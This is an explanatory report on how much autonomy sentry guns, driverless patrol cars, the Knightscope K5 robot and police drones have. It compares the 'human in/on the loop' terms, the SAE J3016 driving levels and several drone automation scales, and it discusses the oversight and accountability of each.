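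The two schemes classify a sentry gun differently if it opens fire at once but has a stop button. By Human Rights Watch's definition, its operator is on the loop because the operator can override it, but on Sharkey's scale the gun is level 5 because software starts the attack alone. The stop button is useful on a gun that fires at rockets over several hours. When the gun fires at one person, the operator may press the button too late to keep that person from being shot.

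### Four sentries

Samsung Techwin unveiled the SGR-A1 sentry in 2006 for the Demilitarized Zone, the strip about four kilometres wide that separates the two Koreas. Its daylight and infrared cameras can detect a person about two miles away by day and about one mile away at night. The sentry can challenge an intruder by loudspeaker, listen for a password and fire a machine gun.

Accounts conflict on whether the SGR-A1 can fire without human approval. In 2007 a Samsung engineer told the magazine IEEE Spectrum that a human should make the ultimate decision about shooting, but the magazine added that the robot had an automatic mode in which it could make that decision itself. In 2010, when the army was trying the sentries out, a company spokesman told the newspaper Stars and Stripes that they could watch automatically but not fire automatically. The public accounts don't explain the difference.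 Samsung may have removed the automatic mode in between, or the spokesman may have been describing how the army had set the guns up. The SGR-A1 is therefore at Sharkey's level 3 on the company's account, but could also run at level 5 on the magazine's.

The South Korean company DoDAAM introduced the **Super aEgis II**, a heavier turret, in 2010. It can find and follow a human-sized target about three kilometres away in daylight. When Simon Parkin visited the company for BBC Future in 2015, an operator had to enter a password to unlock the gun and then give a separate command to shoot. A DoDAAM engineer said the original version could fire by itself, and that the company added the safeguards because customers feared the gun might make a mistake. This account leaves little to dispute about the early design, but it does not show how each buyer has set up its guns. DoDAAM had sold the turret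 to guard airbases in the Middle East, as well as airports and power plants, where the people nearby are mostly workers and travellers.

The Israeli arms company Rafael built the Sentry Tech stations, which hold machine guns in fortified posts along the fence around Gaza. When cameras and other sensors detect movement near the fence, they alert a control room, where soldiers look at the pictures and decide whether to fire by remote control. In 2007, as the army prepared to install the guns, an Israeli commander told Defense News that it would have to keep a person in the loop at least in the early phases. The newspaper also reported a longer-term aim of a "closed-loop" system that would need no human intervention. In descriptions of the guns in use, a soldier fires them. But the commander's remark shows that the army regarded having a person in the loop as a stage of the project, which it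 could change later without replacing the guns.

In September 2022 the Israeli newspaper Haaretz reported that the army had mounted a remotely operated station above a checkpoint on Shuhada Street in Hebron, in the occupied West Bank. The station, made by the Israeli company Smart Shooter, can launch tear gas, stun grenades and sponge-tipped bullets. The army presented it as a trial of crowd-control equipment that did not involve live ammunition. That November the Associated Press reported that such stations used artificial intelligence to track targets, while the company said that a person chose the targets and the ammunition.

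Many headlines about the Hebron station called it an AI gun, and others called it a remote-controlled one. Both descriptions can be accurate, because a soldier can pick someone out remotely and software can then keep the gun pointed at that person as they move. With Smart Shooter's rifle sights, the shooter marks a target and holds the trigger, and the computer releases the shot when it predicts a hit. If the Hebron station works the same way, a soldier chooses the person and authorises the shot, and a computer determines exactly when the gun fires. On Sharkey's scale this could be level 1, provided that the soldier has the time and the view of the street that level 1 requires, but a soldier relying on a camera above a crowded checkpoint may have neither.

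### A border strip and a city street

These four machines do different jobs. In the Demilitarized Zone, almost no one has a reason to be in front of the gun, and the two Koreas have an armistice but no peace treaty. An army there may treat anyone who crosses the line as an enemy until they show otherwise, so detecting a person in the strip is almost enough to select them as a target. The Gaza fence is a less clear case because people farm, scavenge and protest near it.

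Detecting a person on Shuhada Street is almost no help in deciding how to respond, because residents walk through the checkpoint to get home. A soldier or police officer has to judge what someone is doing, whether it is dangerous and whether a warning would be enough. Crowd control of this kind is policing, even when soldiers do it under a military occupation. A sentry's good performance in an empty strip would therefore show very little about how it would perform on a street, even though the human would have the same role in the loop.

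Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025) applies this difference to autonomous weapons, which the group expects both police and armies to use. In law enforcement, force must be necessary and proportionate, and lethal force must be a last resort to protect life. United Nations principles from 1990 limit the use of firearms to a few situations, chiefly an imminent threat of death or serious injury. The group argues that a machine would fail to meet each of these requirements. It might miss a tone of voice or a facial expression that shows whether a threat is real, and it could not talk someone down. People might also behave oddly in front of an armed machine, which might mistake their fear for aggression.

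Human Rights Watch thinks it unlikely that software will ever read people in context as well as a human does, but that forecast may be wrong. The argument about using force only as a last resort depends less on how good the software gets. An officer can step back, take cover, call a colleague who speaks the person's language or wait. A gun on a post can give warnings through a loudspeaker, but it has few other options before shooting, even if its software judges danger perfectly.

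The group doubts that an autonomous weapon could separate peaceful demonstrators from violent ones at a protest or judge how much force to use, and it warns that the mere threat of such weapons could deter people from protesting. It wants a treaty that would apply to peacetime policing as well as war, prohibit autonomous weapons that target people and require meaningful human control over all use of force. It counts at least 129 countries that support negotiating a treaty on these weapons, although most diplomatic discussion since 2014 has been about armed conflict.

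The Hebron station, as its maker describes it, would fall outside the proposed ban. The ban covers weapons that select and engage targets on the basis of sensor data, and a soldier selects this station's targets. The general duty of human control would still apply, because Human Rights Watch attaches that duty to the use of force and not to a type of machine. The worry about protest also applies, since a remote gun above a street may frighten a crowd just as much when a soldier operates it, and the people below can't see whether one does.

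### Changing category with a setting

DoDAAM's Super aEgis II could originally fire by itself, but the company changed it to require a password and a command. This moved the human from out of the loop to in the loop. The company's engineer said the technology was not the obstacle. The change did not require replacing the cameras, motors or barrel. A buyer with access to the software could presumably move the human back out of the loop.

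Just Security describes the same thing in a newer weapon, the Altius drone from the American company Anduril. The drone can carry out a whole mission by itself, and Anduril has marketed it as having an operator "on the loop". Yet the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator must make the final decision on each target, which would put the operator in the loop. The marketing describes what the drone can do, while the chief executive was describing how its users run it. Both are accurate, but a reader who saw only one could put the drone in the wrong category.

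"Human in the loop" describes how a sentry is configured on a given day, though people often use the term as if it were a fixed feature of the model, like its calibre. The difference matters to anyone inspecting or buying one. An outsider looking at a sentry on its post can't tell whether a guard must approve each shot, and a seller can't promise what the owner will do after delivery. This is probably why the company and the magazine could give such different accounts of the SGR-A1.

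The directive handles this better than the loop terms do. It requires senior review for a weapon with both kinds of mode, so the military can't avoid the review by promising to leave the autonomous mode off. A police force could similarly ask a supplier to list every mode in which the machine can apply force and who can switch between them. It would still need a way to find out about modes added by later software updates.

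### How long, and how many machines?

"On the loop" means that a person can stop the machine, but the term doesn't specify how long the person has to do so. Level 6 of Sheridan's scale doesn't specify this either, but the omission is more serious with an armed sentry because no one can undo a shot.

A guard who supervises more sentries may not have time to veto every mistaken shot. Suppose a guard needs 15 seconds to look at a picture and decide whether the person in it is an intruder, and each sentry waits 20 seconds for a veto before it fires. With one sentry, the guard has 5 seconds to spare. If a family crosses the fence and four sentries raise the alarm at once, the guard can veto the first shot, but the other three sentries fire while the guard is still looking at the second picture. The software and veto period have not changed, and the guard is still "on the loop" of all four sentries.

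Real systems leave even less time. The US Army's C-RAM gun detects and tracks incoming rockets and mortar rounds and shoots them down with hundreds of 20-millimetre shells. A person certifies each target, but *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) quotes a former operator who said that the operator "just presses the button" and that this begins to reach the limits of human reaction time. One might defend this for rockets, which have no rights and leave no time for discussion. It would be much harder to defend giving an operator the same few seconds to decide about a person on foot, who moves slowly.

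During the Iraq war in 2003, the Patriot air-defence system shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen. Sharkey blames the demand for a fast veto. His more basic objection to level 4 is that the attack goes ahead unless someone intervenes, whereas under the law of war a person counts as a civilian in case of doubt.

Carnegie Council's *Seven Myths of Using the Term “Human on the Loop”* (2021), by Kobi Leins and Anja Kaspersen, adds problems that would affect a control room. People get bored watching a machine that mostly runs itself, and a sentry may go for weeks without a real intruder. A remote operator also has to cope with network delays and with whatever the cameras miss. Leins and Kaspersen contrast this with the case of Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 judged that a warning of an American nuclear attack was a false alarm. Petrov had 30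 minutes, while automated systems now decide in milliseconds. The comparison fits sentries a little less well, because their designers can make them wait as long as they like before acting against a person on foot. But the designers must choose to build in that delay, and a sentry that waits half an hour for permission effectively has a human in the loop.

The Pentagon's definition of a supervised weapon at least includes a time limit, since the operator must be able to stop the weapon before it does unacceptable damage. If a sentry is firing tear gas at a crowd, stopping it after the first canister might be soon enough. If it is aiming live ammunition at one person, the operator has to be able to stop it before the first shot, so a supervised sentry would need to wait long enough before firing for the operator to decide.

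### Which loop?

A weapon usually has several loops, and the same person can be in one and out of another. The British training card *What does having a person "in the loop" actually mean?* shows this with the AMRAAM, an air-to-air missile that entered service in 1991. The pilot finds an aircraft on radar, decides that it is hostile and launches. The missile then flies to the right area, switches on its own radar, picks up the aircraft and steers itself to the target. The pilot is therefore in the loop for the decision to launch but out of the loop for the guidance to the target. According to the card, the phrase is ambiguous until someone specifies the loop, so two people can honestly give different answers.

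DiNapoli makes the same objection using the example of a driver with adaptive cruise control. The driver is in the loop if the loop includes turning the system on and steering. If it includes only the control of speed and distance, the driver is just watching, and so is on the loop. He thinks the problem grows as machines take on more jobs. The US Air Force is developing uncrewed aircraft that would fly with a crewed fighter, whose pilot would in effect choose the tactics. It isn't clear whether choosing a tactic puts the pilot in the loop for what the uncrewed aircraft does next.

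A border sentry like Sentry Tech has at least four loops. In the first, someone decides where the forbidden zone begins. In the second, sensors and software select which movements trigger an alert. In the third, someone looks at the picture and decides whether to fire. In the fourth, someone or something keeps the gun on the target until it fires. A soldier who presses the button is in the third loop, but may have no part in the second, and sees only the people the sensors have flagged.

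This limits what the soldier can correct. A careful soldier can refuse to fire at a shepherd. But if the software flags shepherds ten times as often as armed men, because they move slowly and come back every day, most alerts will show shepherds, and sooner or later someone will misjudge one. It would still be true that a human authorises every shot, but the soldier in the control room couldn't see that the alerts were skewed, or change them.

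Recent arguments about military software concern the same gap. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, a policy brief by Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande, argues that the whole software chain from sensors to weapons should count as a weapon system in its own right. According to the summary in Small Wars Journal's *The drone is not the weapon. The software commanding it is* (2026), the directive defines autonomy by what the munition does and misses the software above it, which already combines sensor feeds, assigns targets and sets the order of strikes. Similarly, officials in a city with cameras, face recognition and one remotely operated gun might describe the gun accurately but never mention the software that shows the operator where to look.

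### Whether to keep the words

DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, wants the Department of Defense to stop using the loop terms. He objects that it is hard to decide which loop one means, and that the terms set no standard for the human's contribution. Someone who understands the inputs and shapes the result counts as in the loop, and so does someone who presses "fire" whenever a red light comes on. He borrows a list of nine roles that people play in automated decisions from the law professors Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price. Those roles include correcting the machine's errors and being a "warm body" whose presence preserves a job, and "in the loop" covers both equally well.

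He also thinks it draws attention to the operator and away from the people who designed the system. In 2017 the destroyer USS John S. McCain collided with a tanker near Singapore and ten sailors died. The Navy first blamed the crew and charged the captain with homicide. Accident investigators later found that the design of the ship's new touch-screen controls had made the crew's mistakes more likely, because steering control could pass between stations without the crew realising. An operator who fires a sentry at the wrong person because of a confusing screen could well be blamed and charged as the captain was.

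His last objection, that the metaphor puts the machine at the centre and fits the human around it, is weaker because it is about imagery. A guard who must approve each shot has the same power whichever metaphor describes the arrangement.

DiNapoli proposes replacing the loop with meaningful human control, which people would secure at several stages, from design and testing to use. This is a better goal. Human Rights Watch also wants it, and lists some of what it would involve, such as operators who understand how the system works and limits on where and for how long it operates. But it is harder to use as a description of a particular sentry. Just Security finds the phrase as ambiguous as the Pentagon's own standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment", which American diplomats said in 2016 was deliberately vague. Two experts could inspect the Hebron station at length and still disagree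 about whether the soldier's control was meaningful, but they should be able to agree quickly on whether the station can fire without a soldier.

The main case for keeping the loop terms is that they offer a simple test of who authorises force. Even DiNapoli accepts that they may be useful for single, isolated and well-defined decisions, and one shot from a fixed gun at one person is about as close to that as policing or border defence gets. The test works only if the speaker names the decision, as in "a soldier must approve each shot" rather than "there is a human in the loop".

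If the guard is asleep, a sentry gun holds its fire when the guard is in the loop and shoots when the guard is on the loop. For a sentry, whether the human is awake therefore matters as much as the step from level 5 to level 6, and DiNapoli goes too far when he writes that it makes no difference to the terms.

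## What do the driving levels say about a patrol robot or a driverless police car?

The driving levels describe how a person and a machine share the work of driving a car. SAE International first published them in 2014, in document J3016. According to its *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), SAE largely adopted levels that Germany's Federal Highway Research Institute had published in 2013, and added one for a car that can drive itself anywhere. The levels are now so familiar that it is tempting to apply them to anything that moves by itself, including a patrol robot.

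SAE International published the current edition of J3016, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems*, in September 2026. It keeps the six levels but replaces names such as "conditional driving automation" with plainer descriptions. Level 3, for example, is now described as automated driving under defined conditions, where a person must drive after an alert or an obvious fault. SAE warns that these descriptions are not the definitions, which depend on several technical terms.

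### The driving task

The most important of these terms is the dynamic driving task, the moment-to-moment work of driving. It consists of steering, controlling speed, watching the road, responding to what is there, planning manoeuvres, and signalling to other people with lights, horn or gestures. SAE International leaves out what it calls strategic decisions, such as whether and when to travel, where to go and which route to take. A taxi passenger who gives an address makes a strategic decision but does none of the driving task.

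Under J3016, choosing which streets to patrol, and how often, is trip planning and has no effect on a police car's level. The levels therefore leave out one of the main decisions a police force makes. People who live on a street that gets three patrols a night probably care more about that decision than about who is steering.

Watching the road includes detecting, recognising and classifying objects and events, but for driving rather than policing. A car has to recognise a pedestrian well enough to avoid hitting him, but does not have to identify him or check whether there is a warrant for his arrest. The same camera could supply software for both tasks, but only the driving software would count towards the level.

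### Five questions

The definitions also refer to a system's operational design domain, meaning the conditions its makers designed it for, such as certain roads, speeds, weather or hours. Fallback is the response when the system fails or leaves that domain.

The level then depends on whether the system controls either steering or speed, or both at once; whether it also watches the road and responds to what happens there; whether it performs the fallback; and whether its domain has limits.

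| Level | Steering and speed | Watching and responding | Fallback | Domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1 | System does one, driver the other | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 2 | System | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 3 | System | System | A person who is ready to take over | Limited |
| 4 | System | System | System | Limited |
| 5 | System | System | System | Unlimited |

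At Level 2 the driver has to watch the road the whole time, even though the car is steering. At Level 3 the person can look away, but must take over when the system alerts them or when something obvious goes wrong, such as a burst tyre. The system keeps driving for at least several seconds after the alert.

A Level 4 system needs no one to take over, because it can always bring the car to what SAE calls a minimal risk condition, a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash. The car might stop where it is, or pull onto the shoulder, turn on its hazard lights and call for help. A system that can do this on most but not all of its roads is still Level 3. *If Waymo cars are Level 4 automation* (Božović, 2026) uses Waymo's cars as the familiar example of Level 4. Level 5 removes the limits on the domain, although a Level 5 car could still pull over in a flood that a human couldn't drive through.

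Under J3016, a system counts as driving automation only if it does part of the driving continuously. Automatic emergency braking acts for a moment and leaves the driver's job unchanged, so a car with no other automation is Level 0. The bomb-disposal robot that stops before it hits a wall would also be Level 0 if J3016 applied to it, although it could be level 6, level 7 or close to level 10 on Sheridan's scale.

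A level applies to the feature in use, and one car may have several features at different levels. It might offer Level 2 on motorways and Level 4 in a car park, and be at Level 0 when the driver switches everything off. SAE therefore wants people to give a feature's level and its domain together. "A Level 4 patrol car" is an incomplete description without details of where and when the car can drive itself.

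### Remote driving and remote assistance

A police car with no one inside may still have a remote driver, who steers, brakes or accelerates in real time from somewhere else. SAE International calls this "remote driving" and does not count it as automation. SAE avoids the word "teleoperation" because people use it inconsistently.

In remote assistance, the car does all the driving and a person helps when it gets stuck. Suppose a driverless car stops for an object in its lane. An assistant looks through the car's cameras, sees that the object is an empty bag and tells the car to carry on. If the assistant steered the car around the bag instead, that would be remote driving.

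The difference between remote assistance and remote driving matters to a police force that wants to run several cars from one control room. A remote assistant can help one car after another, but a remote driver can drive only one at a time. The difference also affects the level, because a system that sometimes needs a remote person to take over after a failure is Level 3, even if no one is in the car.

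### Who decides the level?

SAE International has the manufacturer assign a car's level based on what it designed the system to do, and no set of tests can establish that level. A Level 5 system does not drop to Level 4 because it meets one road it can't handle. If the person in the driver's seat of a Level 3 car falls asleep, their official role is still to be ready to take over. A Level 4 prototype is still Level 4 while a test driver sits in it and supervises.

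The US Department of Transportation took the same approach in 2016. Its guidance made manufacturers responsible for determining their systems' levels, and the road-safety agency would tell them if it disagreed, according to Mobility Engineering's *U.S. DoT Chooses SAE J3016 for Vehicle-Autonomy Policy Guidance*. China now also requires audits of the manufacturer's safety documents and third-party tests in simulation, on proving grounds and on roads, according to SESEC's *China Issues First Mandatory Standard for L3/L4 Automated Driving System*. These audits and tests can't measure a level either, but they let someone other than the manufacturer check whether the system does what its level implies.

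SAE also denies that the levels are a ranking. Level 4 is not meant to be better or more sophisticated than Level 3, and there is no Level 2.5. Airport shuttles have run at Level 4 for decades because they follow a fixed course behind barriers that keep everything else out. A Level 3 car on open roads in bad weather has a much harder job. But the 2021 edition also refers to "lower levels" and to a "step-wise progression through the levels", so some readers may understandably treat the numbers as a ranking.

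### Criticism of the levels

Level 3 has attracted some of the sharpest criticism. In 2019 Thomas Sheridan, who had helped create the ten levels four decades earlier, and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected that its definition relies on the driver responding properly to a request to take over, which a driver who has been reading for twenty minutes may not do. This problem resembles the lumberjack effect, the worse performance after automation fails that Onnasch and colleagues found in their meta-analysis.

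SAE would presumably answer that a level describes the role a person is supposed to have, whether or not they perform it. This is consistent, but a manufacturer could then correctly label a car Level 3 even if few drivers could take over in time. The Chinese standard addresses this problem by requiring Level 3 systems to monitor whether the driver is ready, according to SESEC.

Another objection is that the levels draw attention to the machine and away from its surroundings. Erik Stayton and Jack Stilgoe argued in 2020 that a self-driving car depends on roads, rules and other people in ways that a scale of increasing autonomy hides. SAE International accepts part of this. It acknowledges that what a system does is independent of the conditions in which it does it, but combines the two in one set of levels "for simplicity". The shuttle and the Level 3 car illustrate the drawback of combining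 them.

Critics also complain that the levels confuse the public. In SAE International's *SAE revises levels of driving automation* (2021), the head of the J3016 committee replied that the document is an engineering standard not aimed at the public. This is a weak defence, because one of J3016's own guiding principles is to be useful in law, the media and public discourse. The plainer descriptions in the 2026 edition suggest that SAE has since taken the complaint more seriously. The new edition also states that J3016 is not a safety standard.

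A better defence is that J3016 gave engineers the common vocabulary they needed. *SAE J3016 as a Learning Device for the Driving Automation Community* (2024) makes this case and adds that the document expanded over time to cover the human roles in automated driving. The 2021 edition has separate terms for a driver, a passenger, a person ready to take over, a dispatcher and a remote assistant, which are far more precise than "in the loop". Other standards bodies have adopted the terms. A 2026 ISO standard for automated motorway driving uses several of them, according to METI, Japan's industry ministry.

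Police buyers can benefit from this precision even if they never use the level numbers. A contract that specifies who performs the fallback, and in what domain, is much harder to dispute than one that calls for an "autonomous" car. SAE rejects that word, partly because some people use it only for Level 5 and others for every level.

### Two driverless patrol cars

In October 2025 the Miami-Dade Sheriff's Office in Florida unveiled PUG (Police Unmanned Ground vehicle), a patrol car that resembles a Ford Explorer and can drive itself. Policing Lab, a nonprofit, donated the car, which would at first appear only at community events, according to Axios' *Self-driving cop car could hit Miami streets soon* (2025). *Miami-Dade Sheriff's Office Unveils Nation's 1st Autonomous Cruiser* (Cetoute, 2025) reports that it will follow preset routes, stay out of high-speed pursuits and carry a deputy for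 at least the first year. SAE discourages the word "unmanned" because it can mislead, as it does for a car with a deputy inside.

The sheriff's office calls the car autonomous, but that does not establish its level. If the deputy has to watch the road throughout, the car is at Level 2. If the deputy can look away but has to take over on request, it is at Level 3. If the car can always bring itself to a safe stop on its routes, it is at Level 4, and the deputy is a passenger for driving purposes. The deputy's presence does not establish the level either, because a Level 4 prototype is still Level 4 while someone supervises it.

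A higher level would not necessarily suit the deputy better. If the deputy sees a robbery and wants to take the wheel, a Level 3 system must hand over the driving as soon as asked. A Level 4 system may delay, for instance until the car is out of a tight bend. That delay is sensible for a sleepy commuter but might infuriate the deputy.

Most of what makes the PUG a police car has no bearing on its level.

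| Job | Who or what does it | Does it affect the driving level? |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the route | People, in advance | No |
| Driving | The automated driving system, with a deputy on board | Yes |
| Watching the street | Cameras, thermal imaging, number-plate readers and a drone | No |
| Deciding whom to stop | Deputies | No |
| Stopping people and issuing tickets | Deputies | No |

The suppliers divide the work in a similar way. In its launch announcement, Policing Lab credits Perrone Robotics with the driving and lists the sensors, crime data and analysis software separately. The sensor data goes to a real-time crime centre, according to Government Fleet's *PUG* (2026). The Miami Herald describes the car as a tool for the sheriff's office and reports that it cannot pull over drivers or issue tickets.

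Watching the street may be the most automated police work the PUG does. A number-plate reader typically checks every passing plate against a list of wanted vehicles automatically. Many ordinary patrol cars already have one, and those cars are at Level 0. According to Miami New Times, the sheriff also mentioned "biometric tools" at the launch, which could mean anything from a fingerprint scanner to face recognition, but none of these would change the driving level.

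A machine's driving and its police work can be automated to completely different degrees. If an officer steers a robot through a railway station by joystick while its software checks every face against a watch list, the robot's driving is at Level 0 but its identification is fully automated. A driverless car that only sends video to an officer, who makes every policing decision, is at Level 4. Someone who knew only these levels would probably worry more about the car, even though the robot's automated identification is the greater concern.

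For now, any driving level given to the PUG reflects its design more than its work on patrol, because there is little record to judge it by. Government Fleet described the car in January 2026 as able to operate on its own for most of the day, but a spokesperson for the sheriff told Refresh Miami that it was not yet active in the field and that the pilot had no end date.

Raleigh's plan is at an earlier stage. *Could Driverless Patrol Cars Be Next?* reports that the city's police chief was pitching the idea in October 2026. If no one sits in the cars, they will need either a Level 4 system or a Level 3 system with a person ready to drive remotely.

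A member of staff at Raleigh's crime centre could therefore have any of three jobs: watching the cars' live video, helping a car that is stuck, or standing by to drive one. The city could give all three to the same person, but someone watching a fight on one screen may not notice that a car on another needs a driver. Council members could ask how many cars each person would look after, and which job comes first when two come up at once.

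### The Knightscope K5

J3016 does not cover the K5, so anyone who gives the robot a driving level is making an analogy. The standard applies to motor vehicles, which SAE International defines as machines designed to provide conveyance on public streets, roads and highways. The K5 patrols car parks, which are roadways under J3016 if the public can use them, but it carries no one and often works indoors.

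The driving levels fit a patrol robot's movement fairly well. Before a K5 starts patrolling, staff map the site and mark out where it may go. The robot then finds its own way around people and obstacles at walking pace. The mapped area is its operational design domain. In New York's trial, which began in 2023, the domain was the main part of the Times Square subway station, excluding the platforms, between midnight and six in the morning. In Dublin, Ohio, which began a trial in 2025, it was a public park.

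A K5 that could always stop safely within a defined area would resemble a Level 4 car. Stopping safely is easier at walking pace than at 60 miles an hour, but the robot must still detect when it has reached the edge of the area. In 2017, a K5 in Washington, DC, rolled into a fountain.

Apart from driving, the K5's software can flag a person or a number plate and notify a guard or the police, who decide what to do. Knightscope's seven levels of security distinguish the robot's role from the human response more clearly than the word "autonomous" does.

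A city would also learn very little from a driving level about what it gets for its money. Observers in Times Square rarely saw the K5 leave its charging pad. Under SAE's rules, this would not change the robot's level, because the level depends on what the maker designed it to do, not on how much it patrols.

Nationally, the news organisation Proof News counted at least 21 security-robot deployments, according to NPR's *The rise and fall of AI-assisted robot guards and cops* (2026), the same total as in 404 Media's article. Many have ended, but here too that does not show that the robots drove badly. A K5 could navigate perfectly and the customer could still end the contract because guards ignored its alerts or a camera on a pole was cheaper. Buyers would learn more from a log of the hours the robot patrolled, the alerts it sent and how people responded to them.

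### When a safe stop isn't enough

Stopping safely ends most driving emergencies because the danger comes from the moving car, but a police emergency usually involves other people and continues after the robot stops. In 2019, a woman in a park in Huntington Park, California, saw a fight break out and pressed the emergency button on a K5 robot. NBC News reported that the robot told her to step out of the way and continued its patrol. The button did not yet connect to the police department, and someone else had to call 911. There was nothing wrong with the robot's driving, and stopping would not have helped her.

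A police force could still use SAE's method by stating a domain and a fallback for each function. The table below does this for an invented driverless patrol car that reads number plates and has no weapon.

| Function | Domain | Fallback |
|---|---|---|
| Movement | Six downtown streets, up to 25 miles an hour, no snow | The car pulls over and calls for help |
| Detection | In-state plates within 10 metres, checked against a list less than a day old | The software stops sending alerts and notifies the crime centre |
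| Selection | An operator is on duty and has live video | A second operator takes over; if neither answers within two minutes, a patrol sergeant gets a call |
| Force | None, since the car has no means of using it | Officers within five minutes' drive respond in person |

SAE International expects a Level 3 or 4 system to monitor its own limits and to stop operating outside them. This works quite well for reading plates, since a plate reader could do something similar by checking the age of its list. It works less well for software that is supposed to detect suspicious behaviour. Such software may classify the movements of a man having a seizure as drunken or aggressive. If it can't tell the difference, it also can't report that it is outside its limits.

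Selection is harder still, because doing nothing is not always safe. If an operator doesn't answer an alert about a stolen car, a thief may get away, or an innocent driver with a similar plate may be spared a frightening stop. If the alert is about a missing child, not answering could be disastrous. Pulling over is an adequate fallback for most driving failures, but no single fallback suits every kind of alert.

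In most of these rows the fallback is a person. The car's driving could be at Level 4 while its police work resembled Level 3, because someone in the crime centre must be ready to take over. Inagaki and Sheridan's objection then applies to the operator as much as to a driver, and more strongly if the operator supervises several cars. The driving levels do not address whether the operator's check of an alert is worth much.

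SAE's rule about continuous operation should not carry over to a police scale. The rule excludes emergency braking because it lasts only a moment and doesn't change the driver's job. An electric shock or a gunshot also lasts only a moment, so a police scale that excluded them for that reason would omit the actions for which a person most needs to be accountable.

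## How much of a police drone flight is automated?

Some police forces already send drones to emergency calls without anyone steering them, while driverless patrol cars are still at the trial stage. These forces' drone-as-first-responder programmes launch drones from fixed bases. *Drone as First Responder*, a January 2026 brief from CJTTEC, estimates that 1,700 American agencies use drones and that several dozen have such a programme. The division of work between people and software varies by city.

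### From the call to the launch

Chula Vista started the first American drone-as-first-responder programme in October 2018, as part of a federal trial of drones in shared airspace. *Drone as First Responder Programs* (King, Major and McCollum, 2023) describes the crew. A teleoperator, who is also an experienced first responder, flies the drone and points its camera, usually from police headquarters. A licensed pilot stands on a roof with a controller in hand, ready to take over, and trained observers watch the sky for other aircraft.

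In most programmes, one or more people follow the emergency calls and decide which ones need a drone. In Brookhaven, Georgia, a communications operator listens to each call live and runs through a mental checklist that includes the type of call, the safety of the officers and whether the drone could show them anything before they arrive. If the operator decides to send a drone, they ask a pilot on one of two rooftops to launch it. The drone often arrives within 70 seconds.

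Newer systems can move the decision to launch out of the control room. Miami Beach is testing a feature for traffic stops in which an officer asks for backup, the officer's body camera broadcasts its position, and a drone takes off and flies there. A person still requests the drone, but from the roadside. CJTTEC also describes software called Aerodome that can assess whether an emergency call warrants a drone and launch the nearest one, and some systems launch on a signal from a gunshot detector.

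### In the air

In Brookhaven, the rooftop pilot launches the drone. Other forces keep theirs in docks, boxes that shelter and charge a drone and let it take off with no one nearby. With software from the manufacturer BRINC, for example, staff type in an address or drop a pin on a map, and the drone flies there.

Redmond, Washington, and Miami Beach, Florida, both use the Skydio X10 drone. Redmond mainly lets its drones fly themselves, while Miami Beach flies most missions by hand because the city is compact and the pilots work closely with officers on the ground.

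Drones have to avoid fixed obstacles such as buildings and trees, and Redmond's police chief praised the way the drones avoid collisions. Other aircraft are harder to avoid. Chula Vista's teleoperator sees only the camera feed and could miss a low-flying helicopter, so the rooftop pilot needs a controller. Aerodome can detect and avoid nearby aircraft, and Redmond plans to add ground radar because local companies want to start drone deliveries.

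An operator who is watching a suspect through the drone's camera may not be watching where the drone is going. In the National Academies' *Human-Systems Integration Issues for UASs and Automation Technologies*, the human-factors researcher Mica Endsley says that drone operators lose track of their surroundings partly because the sensors have a narrow view and often don't point in the direction of flight.

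Police also use drones to follow people who run away. An operator can fly the drone by hand or select a person and let software follow them. Drones for photography and filming could already follow a person and steer around obstacles by 2019, according to Radovic (2019) in *Tech Talk*. The software needs a target, and choosing that person is a separate task from following them.

People still do most of the interpreting of what the drone's camera shows. In 2019 Chula Vista sent a drone to a report of a man waving a handgun outside a taco shop. The teleoperator watched him light a cigarette with it and told the officers, who approached without drawing their weapons. On another call, about a fight at a petrol station, the teleoperator saw no one fighting and phoned the shop clerk, who said the men had left. Chula Vista reports that about a quarter of its drone flights end with no officers needed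 on the ground, a decision that depends partly on how the teleoperator interprets the scene.

The return is the easiest part to automate. Staff can recall a drone manually, but many dock-based drones fly back, land and start charging by themselves. Someone may then check the drone for damage, in person or through the dock's cameras.

### Three scales for drones

Several groups have adapted the driving levels to drones. Radovic's version comes from the market-research firm Drone Industry Insights. The drone company Exyn published another, in which Kumar, Derenick and colleagues, in *The Challenges of Building Truly Robust Robotic Autonomy*, replace the dynamic driving task with a "dynamic flight task". JARUS, an international group of aviation regulators, has a scheme for assessing automation one function at a time, which Bloch-Hansen, Llucia and colleagues (2023), in *JARUS methodology for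 evaluation of automation for UAS operations*, set out. ("UAS" stands for uncrewed aircraft systems.)

| Level | Drone Industry Insights | Exyn | JARUS, for a single function |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The pilot controls every movement | The operator does all the flying | The human does it without help |
| 1 | The drone can hold its height or position while the pilot steers | The drone keeps to the turning and tilting rates that the operator sets | The machine helps, for example by supplying information |
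| 2 | The drone flies a preset path and the pilot watches | The drone can also return to its take-off point by GPS | The human leads and the machine does part of it |
| 3 | The drone stops at an obstacle and alerts the pilot, who must pay attention throughout | The drone flies between set points and avoids obstacles; a person must be ready to take over | The machine does it and the human monitors continuously |
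| 4 | The drone finds its own way around obstacles and has backup systems | The drone explores a chosen area and can get itself to safety if something fails | The machine does it and alerts the human to problems |
| 5 | The drone flies itself in all conditions | The drone flies itself in all conditions | The machine does it, and the human normally can't step in |

A person's job at the same numbered level can be quite different from one scale to another. At Level 3, a driver can look away from the road, but Radovic's pilot and the JARUS supervisor have to keep paying attention. A city might therefore need to staff a Level 3 car and a Level 3 drone differently.

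Radovic also adds a "Level 3+" for drones kept in boxes, on the grounds that no human has to supervise the flight. This fits poorly with the rest of the scale, because Radovic says that automatic take-off and landing make a Level 2 drone easier to handle but no more autonomous, yet adds half a level for a box that provides charging and a timetable. Radovic's example is a survey drone that flies the same path over a mine twice a week, whereas a police drone goes somewhere different on every call.

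The JARUS scheme is the most useful of the three for a drone because a drone's jobs differ so much. EU Drone Port's *JARUS Methodology for Evaluation of Automation* uses airspeed as an example. At Level 2 the pilot sets the speed and the drone adjusts the rotors, at Level 3 the drone chooses the speed while the pilot supervises, and at Level 4 the pilot is notified only if the drone breaches a limit. A "follow-me" mode combines several functions, including sensing the person, controlling the flight and responding to obstacles, and each can have a different level.

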